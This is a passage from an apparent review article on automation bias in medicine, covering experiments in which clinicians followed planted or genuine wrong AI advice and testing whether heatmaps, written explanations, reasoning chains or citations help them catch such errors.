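Dratsch and colleagues (2023) reported one of the largest drops in accuracy from planted errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and gave them a wrong AI suggestion for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

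In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the same radiologists read chest X-rays for lung cancer with and without AI. The unaided baseline largely rules out the possibility that they made more errors with wrong AI advice simply because those images were harder. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of the abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. False positives rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

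The Michigan experiment showed heatmaps only with high scores. In the lung study, radiologists followed false all-clears as well as false alarms, and they missed more cancers. A heatmap of the Michigan kind would have given them nothing to inspect when the AI gave a false all-clear.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without any AI recommendations.

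### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors may find a dangerous dose easier to recognise than a wrong diagnosis, because the number can look absurd. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician first prescribed doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). An AI then recommended either safe or unsafe doses, with four kinds of explanation on the same screen, and the physician could revise the prescription.

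The physicians' final vasopressor doses were on average 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute from the safe recommendations and 0.30 from the unsafe ones. Before they saw any advice, their own doses differed from the group average by about 0.04, so the large 0.30 gap suggests that they mostly refused the unsafe vasopressor advice. The fluid results are harder to interpret because final doses were about as far from the unsafe advice (155 millilitres an hour) as from the safe advice (171), and physicians disagreed widely about fluid to begin with.

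The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which showed that they fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, so something about the unsafe advice caught their attention. Nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the team acknowledges that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference that small. The study found no evidence that the explanations alerted the physicians, but it can't rule out that they did.

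*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 physical simulation study, also used six patient scenarios and both safe and unsafe advice. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Physicians whose first doses were furthest from the group average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

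In the most recent sepsis experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical care physicians made treatment decisions for six complex written cases. None of the AI conditions significantly changed the quality of those decisions compared with working unaided. The same researchers had found, in records of past patients, that their model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatment doctors had actually given. The experiment therefore shows that an apparently good model can fail to improve decisions, but it is weak evidence that wrong advice is harmless, because physicians who change little in response to good advice may respond the same way to bad advice.

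### Correct advice with a scrambled explanation

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the explanation, whereas the experiments above that planted errors put them in the advice. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten items that most affected each recommendation, such as earlier doses and blood glucose readings.

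In the main part of the study, eight clinicians set doses for 40 patients in three rounds: alone, with the model's dose, and with the dose plus the explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 when the explanation was added, but the last improvement was not significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. The explanation clearly raised confidence but may not have improved accuracy. Clinicians also saw the same patients in every round, and the rounds came in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

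For ten patients, the team then replaced the real explanation with a faulty one by randomly shuffling the items and their effects. Experts checked that none of the resulting combinations was medically plausible. The recommended dose still came from the model, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the assistance shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among the four junior clinicians.

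This shows that clinicians were paying attention to the explanations, since otherwise nonsense would have had no effect. But He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. A doctor who gave the right dose but became less sure after reading a nonsensical explanation could therefore count as having benefited less, even though doubt is the right reaction. With eight clinicians and ten patients, the result suggests that bad explanations can make good advice less useful, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

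### The results side by side

In the table, "points" are percentage points. For the antidepressant experiment they are hundredths of the 0-to-1 score.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Loss from wrong advice | Change made by the explanation when advice was wrong | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2023 | One of three scores in half of the AI cases | 11.3 points below no advice | +2.3 points, not significant | Systematic |
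| Jacobs and colleagues, 2021 | 4 of 12 | 5.8 points below no advice | −3.6 (features) and +2.9 (rules), both uncertain | Scattered |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 2 of 8 | About 40 points (radiologists) and 38 (others) below correct advice | Not tested | Scattered |
| Boxes against typical examples, 2022 | 2 of 8 | 69 points (boxes) and 59 (examples) below correct advice | Boxes 2.5 points worse than examples, not significant | Scattered |
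| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | 12 of 40 | 60 points (inexperienced) and 37 (very experienced) below correct advice | Not tested | Scattered |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | None | Not tested | Not tested; marks added 3 to 6 points to correct advice | None |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | Safe or unsafe doses | Not measured as accuracy | No clear extra attention to explanations | Scattered |
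| He and colleagues, 2026 | None; the explanations were wrong | Not tested | Not tested; scrambled explanations reduced the benefit of the advice | Scattered |

Wrong advice reduced accuracy in every experiment that deliberately included it and measured accuracy, whether the task was diagnosis or choosing a drug, and whether or not participants believed the advice came from an AI. The Michigan experiment attracted so much attention because it is the only one in which the errors had a common cause that an explanation could have revealed (last column).

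Clinicians' impressions were a poor guide to how the advice affected them. The antidepressant prescribers were almost as confident with wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as with none (3.67). The intensive care physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of the four kinds of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at each. A hospital will therefore learn little from asking its doctors whether explanations help them catch errors.

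*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review from 2026, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. These totals combine studies in which the AI was mostly right with studies in which it was deliberately wrong, so they don't show whether explanations protect clinicians from errors. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports a breast ultrasound experiment in which 28 clinicians received progressively more information from a model that was 81% accurate. More explanation did not always improve diagnosis or trust, but the experiment used the model's actual errors rather than deliberately wrong advice.

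Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, is more cautious about the harm itself. He argues that the evidence comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. His criticism is fair about size, and none of these experiments followed clinicians over time. It is less persuasive about the direction of the effect, because separate teams found the same direction with different tasks and in different specialties.

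### Does expertise protect clinicians?

More specialised or experienced clinicians usually resisted wrong advice better, though many still followed it. Radiologists rejected about half of the wrong X-ray advice, while other physicians rejected 38%. When the advice was wrong, very experienced mammogram readers got more than twice as many images right as inexperienced ones. Junior doctors also suffered most from the scrambled insulin explanations.

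In the 2021 X-ray experiment, however, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, compared with correct advice. Radiologists were more accurate than other physicians when the advice was wrong because they were more accurate throughout. Roy and colleagues cite an older mammography study that found the opposite pattern. Computer-aided detection, the software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms before deep learning, raised sensitivity by 0.016 among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 0.145 among the six most discriminating. Skilled readers have more correct answers to lose, and a tool less accurate than they are can do little to help them.

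The Michigan experiment tested hospital clinicians who treat respiratory failure, so the closest comparison is with the non-radiologists in the X-ray experiments. Those physicians gained the most from marks on the image when the advice was right, but they were also more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The largest figures in the table compare wrong advice with correct advice, while the Michigan and antidepressant figures compare it with no advice, so the table doesn't show that wrong advice does ten times more damage in radiology than in psychiatry. If clinicians got 70% of cases right alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, the loss would be 20 points compared with no advice and 40 points compared with correct advice.

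The researchers also marked the answers differently. The Michigan figure averages three diagnoses per patient when only one of the scores was biased, which makes the loss look smaller. Jacobs and colleagues gave half marks for a fair choice of drug. Their wrong recommendation came first in a list whose other four drugs were reasonable, so a clinician who doubted it could see good alternatives.

The antidepressant prescribers' scores fell by about 16% of baseline and the Michigan clinicians' by about 15%. The similarity is a coincidence, because the two studies used different scoring systems.

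The experiments differed most in their explanations, which limits what the others can contribute to the Michigan question. In the X-ray studies, researchers prepared findings, boxes and example images that fitted the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who saw a box around a supposed pneumonia had, if anything, more reason to believe the diagnosis. If such explanations fail to protect doctors, it is probably because they contain no warning. The Michigan heatmaps did contain one, since they showed that the biased model had used regions unrelated to the disease, but the accuracy of clinicians who saw them still fell by 9.1 percentage points.

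## Do written explanations from language models work better than heatmaps?

The evidence so far suggests that written explanations don't work better than heatmaps when the advice is wrong, which is when clinicians most need them. The heatmap of the 82-year-old's X-ray colours her collarbones and spine, and the doctor has to work out why. A written explanation can give him a reason he can check, such as a cloudy patch at the base of the right lung. But a language model can also describe a patch that isn't there, in the assured wording of a radiologist's report. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained non-trivial errors.

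### Text and heatmaps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) made the most direct comparison. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly seeking people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. For every X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. One block showed the suggestion alone. The others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation of a sentence or so, or both. Participants saw the blocks in random order and believed that each used a different AI, although the same model made all the suggestions.

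The researchers chose the X-rays so that the model's suggestions were right for 70% of them. The wrong suggestions were the model's own mistakes. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants given only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. These differences pass the usual 5% threshold, but the team made several such comparisons, so they are only moderate evidence.

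Written explanations misled participants most when the text was largely true. If the model's suggestion was wrong but the radiologists had rated its explanation as relatively correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation. In one example, the model wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and the radiologists rated its explanations highly. A cloudy patch in a lung can come from infection, fluid or blood, so a sentence that correctly describes its position and size fits several diagnoses. A doctor who checks the sentence against the image and finds it accurate may take this as confirmation of the diagnosis as well.

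The reverse happened when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. Participants then did 6.6 points better with text than with heatmaps, because they were more willing to agree with the model whatever it had written. They agreed with 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text does not seem to have made them better at judging when the model was right.

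When the quality of a heatmap did not match the quality of the advice, as when a plausible map came with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. Combining heatmaps with text worked best when good explanations came with right suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions. Accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone. The team suggests that readers could check the text against the map.

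Participants liked the text far more than the heatmaps. About 39% ranked it first among the four conditions, compared with about 7% for heatmaps. They also estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, though the two were equally accurate by design.

Kayser and colleagues used a purpose-built model that had learned to imitate sentences from radiology reports, and its output was much shorter than a current chatbot's. Sánchez notes that none of the studies in his review directly tested whether the fluency of generative models makes automation bias worse. The X-ray experiment comes close, but it compares written explanations with heatmaps. A direct test of fluency would give clinicians the same wrong reason in polished and in halting prose.

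### A bare diagnosis, a list or a chain of reasoning

Written explanations also differ from one another. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short case description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a public quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

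A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, in one of three formats:

- The bare diagnosis gave a single best guess with little or no explanation.
- The differential list gave the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each.
- The step-by-step explanation set out a chain of reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

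The table gives accuracy as the difference from the control group in percentage points. "Followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or GPT-4's first choice when it gave a list. Where there is a range, the two figures are for cases with a correct explanation and cases with an incorrect one.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy against control | 95% confidence interval | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
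|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Differential list | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of five) | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanation clearly improved on radiologists working alone. It also beat the model's diagnosis without an explanation by 7.2 points, although the interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

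The last column supports that conclusion only in part. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed wrong advice far less often than with the list, but about as often (30%) as with the bare diagnosis (25% to 31%). If the reasoning had exposed errors, they should have followed wrong advice less often than with the bare diagnosis. The gain over the bare diagnosis seems to have come from right advice, which radiologists accepted slightly more often and GPT-4 gave more often. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct case out of 20, and that alone could account for several of the 7.2 points.

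The team checked this in two ways, with different results. When it adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When it kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. The researchers note that this second check excludes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. The wrong advice in the step-by-step group also involved only four patients, so one misleading or obviously flawed case could change the 30% figure a lot.

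The result for the list is more worrying because doctors routinely write differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete and so stop radiologists from considering others.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first alone, then after seeing ten suggested diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved their scores, mostly among the less specialised doctors, but the reasoning added no significant improvement.

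In some cases the list did not contain the correct diagnosis. The researchers call these responses "biased", but the errors had no common direction, so they were not systematically biased in the sense used for the Michigan models. The odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times higher when the list lacked the diagnosis, and about 54 times higher after the physician had also read the reasoning. The intervals around both figures run from single digits to several thousand, too wide to tell whether the reasoning helped or hurt. An answer that "stayed the same" could also have been right from the start. Reading the reasoning did not visibly help physicians recover from a list that lacked the diagnosis, but every physician went through the steps in the same order, and no group saw the reasoning without the list.

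### When the advice comes with citations

A citation should be easier to check than a chain of reasoning because it leads to a text the model did not write. Chanda and colleagues studied this with CORA, a dermatology assistant they had built. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a standard textbook, then chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question. Physicians in the study saw the answer and the passages CORA had used, with relevant sentences highlighted. The model wrote no argument of its own, so a wrong answer could come with accurate passages about the right disease.

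The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, answered 16 questions each. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answer and sources. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer.

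The overall acceptance rate was 64.3% and the overall resistance rate was 64.6%, but both differed sharply depending on whether the physician thought the sources supported the answer.

| | Physician judged at least one source supportive | Physician judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

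When physicians believed that a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, but the intervals around the two resistance rates (17% to 53%, and 79% to 100%) don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

The meaning of the gap depends on how the team measured support. After choosing an answer alone, each physician saw CORA's answer, rated every cited passage as "supports" or "does not support", and then decided whether to keep or change the original answer. The instructions asked physicians to judge each passage regardless of whether the answer seemed right. Every answer came with citations, and the team only observed which ones physicians found supportive, rather than assigning good and bad citations at random.

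A physician's rating may therefore be partly a result of being persuaded, not a cause. A doctor who is unsure of her own answer may read a passage generously and also be ready to switch, while one who is certain may dismiss the same passage and keep her answer. These tendencies would produce the pattern in the table even if citations had no effect. On some questions, the wrong option may also be closer to what the textbook says. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful-reliance figures are imprecise and observational. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches the topic, one that contradicts the answer, or no passage.

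Chanda and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations had been picked at random. The participants were not experts, though, and the experiment measured stated trust, not decisions.

It was reasonable for the physicians to rely on support, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source and on 65.8% of the others. Believing an answer when a source backs it works well on average, but it fails on the minority of wrong answers that come with a relevant passage. The study conditions also favoured the assistant. The questions came only from the 45% of the original set for which CORA's own check found that the search had returned enough evidence, and every physician had to assess each source before deciding, which a busy doctor may not do.

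### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

In two randomized trials, researchers inserted errors into the model's output, whereas the errors in the studies of GPT-4, o1 and CORA were the models' own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

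Three physicians graded the answers on diagnosis, supporting and opposing evidence, and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the second group scored 14.0 points lower overall (interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points lower on the leading diagnosis alone.

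These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the harm was limited to those three, the overall score on them fell by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice. As in the X-ray studies by Gaube and colleagues, the comparison is with correct advice, not with no advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped, but the loss was still large after 20 hours of training.

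The other trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same format with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received deliberate errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived these case ratings from three other language models. The group that saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much the errors lowered scores.

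The two trials show that wrong advice from a chatbot misleads trained physicians. Neither trial varied the explanation, so they don't show whether a one-line answer would have misled physicians less.

A simulation with no planted errors gives a reason for caution about all the figures on following wrong advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen part of the consultations, the doctors saw an assistant's suggested diagnoses with brief reasons while they talked. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background, hidden from them.

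When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the display and 38.8% without it. Doctors who never saw the suggestion presumably made the same mistake because the same symptoms misled them and the assistant. Overreliance could therefore explain only the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. The radiologists' 63% to 80% for wrong lists probably includes some of this shared error too. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three by 12.3 points. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the team's affiliations.

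### What carries over to a systematically biased model

All the errors in these experiments were scattered rather than tied to the patient's age or weight. The Michigan experiment is still the only one to test explanations against a systematic bias. Its heatmaps recovered little of the lost accuracy, and it did not include written explanations.

The findings about resisting wrong advice still matter for systematic bias. The Michigan age model gives wrong advice about every patient aged 80 or over who doesn't have pneumonia. An assistant that raises average accuracy by 12 points doesn't help the 82-year-old if her doctor follows its wrong advice. The X-ray experiment suggests that doctors are less likely to reject wrong advice when it comes with only a written explanation than when it comes with a heatmap.

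The findings provide much less evidence about whether text would reveal the bias itself. To warn the doctor, the explanation would have to give the patient's age as the reason for the score, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. Bokov and colleagues cite 2023 research in which language models' step-by-step reasoning justified answers after the fact and left out the information that had led to them. In the system that Kayser and colleagues built, one part of the model predicts the finding and another part, trained on sentences from real radiology reports, writes an explanation for that prediction. Radiologists justify a diagnosis of pneumonia by describing the lungs, so if the prediction came from the density of the patient's bones, the text would probably still describe a lung. Grad-CAM, by contrast, works from the network's own calculations, so it could highlight her collarbones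 and spine.

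## Why did the explanations recover so little of the lost accuracy?

The most likely reason is that a heatmap leaves too much for the clinician to work out. She has to infer from a patch of colour on an X-ray that the score is worthless, and many of the Michigan participants did not know a model could be biased in this way.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared maps with no maps and varied nothing else about the explanation, so it can't show why the maps helped so little or where clinicians went wrong. The maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost (with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2). Clinicians may have found the maps too much effort to check, or the maps may have raised their trust in the model's score. They may have settled on a diagnosis from the score before looking at the map. The study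 may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. More than one of these could be true, but each predicts a different result if researchers change the experiment.

### A heatmap marks a place, not a reason

The networks that read X-rays process an image in layers, each of which produces a set of feature maps, or small grids of numbers. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For example, one map might respond to thin bone and another to cloudy lung. The final layers combine the maps into a score for each disease.

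Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a way to trace a score back to the last set of feature maps. The method calculates how much the score would change if each number in a map rose slightly, a quantity called the gradient. It then averages the gradients over the whole map to get a single weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

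Here *y* is the score for the disease, *A* is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each a 2-by-2 grid laid over the 82-year-old's X-ray. One responds to thin bone and the other to cloudy lung. Every gradient is 0.5 in the bone map and −0.2 in the cloud map, so these are also the maps' weights.

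| Part of the X-ray | Bone map | Cloud map | Weighted sum | Negatives set to zero | Colour, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (collarbone) | 4 | 0 | 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Top right (upper lung) | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left (lower lung) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Bottom right (spine) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The collarbone gets the strongest colour, the spine gets three quarters as much, and the lungs get almost none. The doctor sees only the last column. The calculation adds the bone map and the cloud map together, so the heatmap no longer contains any record of which pattern produced the colour. (In a real network the feature maps don't come with names like "thin bone" either.)

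The calculation loses other information too. In the example, the upper lung lowers the pneumonia score, but the doctor sees the same blank patch as if the model had ignored it. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the target object. Rescaling also gives the strongest cell full colour in every map, so a score with weak support looks as vivid as one with strong support.

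The maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches that grid over the whole image. On a chest X-ray about 40 centimetres wide, each cell would be nearly 3 centimetres wide. Ribs are narrower than that and overlap the lungs in the image, so it can be hard to tell whether the colour marks a rib or the lung.

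To make use of her map, the 82-year-old's doctor must notice that the colour lies on her collarbones and take this as information instead of a quirk of the display. He must know that collarbones have no bearing on pneumonia, and conclude that the score reflects something other than her lungs, probably her age. He must then give the score no weight, and it is easy to make the mistake of treating it as evidence against pneumonia instead. Even if he does all this, he still has to diagnose her unaided, and may get it wrong.

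The maps could recover very little of the lost accuracy even if clinicians were not especially careless. If 80% of clinicians managed each of those four steps, and success at one did not depend on success at another, only 41% would complete all four. With a success rate of about two thirds at each step, only 20% would, which matches the share of lost accuracy recovered in the experiment.

The other two planted biases may have been harder to recognise than age. In the heart failure model, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the map highlighted body fat. Obesity is a risk factor for heart failure, so a doctor could mistake this for sound medical reasoning. The COPD model responded to an image filter, which alters the whole X-ray and so leaves the map no obvious area to highlight.

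If the explanations failed mainly because they left out the reason for the score, a sentence stating that reason ("this score depends on the patient's age") should recover much more accuracy than a map. The share of lost accuracy recovered should also be largest for the age bias and smallest for the filter. The Michigan groups were too small to show this pattern reliably.

### Do heatmaps reveal shortcuts at all?

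This account assumes that the heatmap contains a warning that a better-prepared reader could use, but tests of heatmaps in general support that assumption only for some shortcuts.

The first favourable evidence comes from the original paper, in which Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search engine images of each. It got 82% right on test images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the team to check the training images, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test.

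The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses a cruder shortcut, a white square in the corner of an image that marks it as a car. Grad-CAM's strongest colour fell on the square in 100% of the test images that contained it, and on the same corner in 92% of images without it. The textbook counts the second result as a success because the network still depended on that spot. But a reader who didn't know about the square would see colour on an empty corner and have little idea what it meant.

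In both cases the shortcut was visible, and the people reading the maps were looking for a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which the reader does not know what the shortcut is. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images among hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, then trained networks that demonstrably relied on the added signal.

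One study tested four methods that colour an image to show what a network relied on, though not Grad-CAM. When the network relied on a tag in hand X-rays, the coloured region matched the tag moderately to closely, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When the network relied on a blur instead, none of the methods revealed it reliably. The methods also tended to colour the tag when the network did not rely on it (0.46 to 0.61), so colour on a suspicious feature does not prove that a model is at fault.

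The same team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4. With coloured maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have created some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. Those participants had received both the warning and an explanation that measured how much the model relied on particular named features.

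*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to expose an unknown shortcut. It proposes a way to score any method on this ability.

Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM can also colour places the model did not use, because it averages the gradients. In the worked example, if the four gradients in the bone map were 1.6 for the collarbone, 0.2 for each part of the lung and 0 for the spine, instead of 0.5 everywhere, their average would still be 0.5. Grad-CAM would produce the same picture, with strong colour on the spine, even though the spine would contribute nothing to the score.

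Draelos and Carin propose multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding the maps together. In the example this gives 6.4 for the collarbone, 0 for the spine and slightly negative values for the lungs, so only the collarbone keeps its colour. The two methods agree for networks that average each feature map just before a single final layer, because every cell in a map then has the same gradient. Whether the fault could have affected the Michigan maps therefore depends on how the team built its network.

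*RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which some heatmaps hardly changed after researchers randomised the network's weights. Such heatmaps must reflect things like edges in the image more than the network's decision. This criticism apparently doesn't apply to the heatmap used here, Grad-CAM, which passes the check according to Draelos and Carin.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a single saliency map can also miss a shortcut that the model uses all the time, and proposes combining the maps from many images. Developers can do this, though *RoentMod* notes that experts then have to go through large sets of maps by hand. A doctor diagnosing a patient has only that patient's map.

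These faults probably don't explain the Michigan result, at least for the age bias, because the team's example map highlighted bone. They matter more for biases that nobody planted. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes networks that exploit cues people can't readily see, and a heatmap for such a network may show nothing that a reader could recognise as a warning.

### Most participants did not know that models can be biased

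A doctor who believes that models make only random errors has no reason to use a heat map to check the model. If the map highlights the spine, he may treat this as a technical detail or assume that the model has found something there that he can't see. According to AuntMinnie, two thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased, so they may have read the maps this way.

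The figure is at least consistent with the small recovery. If only the informed third could use the maps, and all of them used them perfectly, the maps would have recovered a third of the 11.3-point loss, or about 3.8 points. If everyone else recovered nothing, the observed 2.3 points would mean that informed clinicians recovered about 6.9 points on average.

The Michigan team could look for this pattern by splitting the heatmap group by answers to that survey question. But each group would have only about 75 informed clinicians, so the interval around the result would be about 1.7 times as wide as the published one. Clinicians who know about biased models may also differ in other ways, such as being younger or more sceptical of software, so the comparison would not show that the knowledge caused any difference.

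Some evidence suggests that knowing in general that AI can be wrong is not enough. A warning made no difference to the participants who used coloured maps in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, and Pakistani physicians lost accuracy when ChatGPT's answers contained planted errors, even after a 20-hour course on AI. But neither group learned a specific rule for reading a heatmap. If explanations fail mainly because clinicians do not know how to read them, a short lesson that teaches such a rule should recover much of the lost accuracy, while a general warning that AI can be biased should do little.

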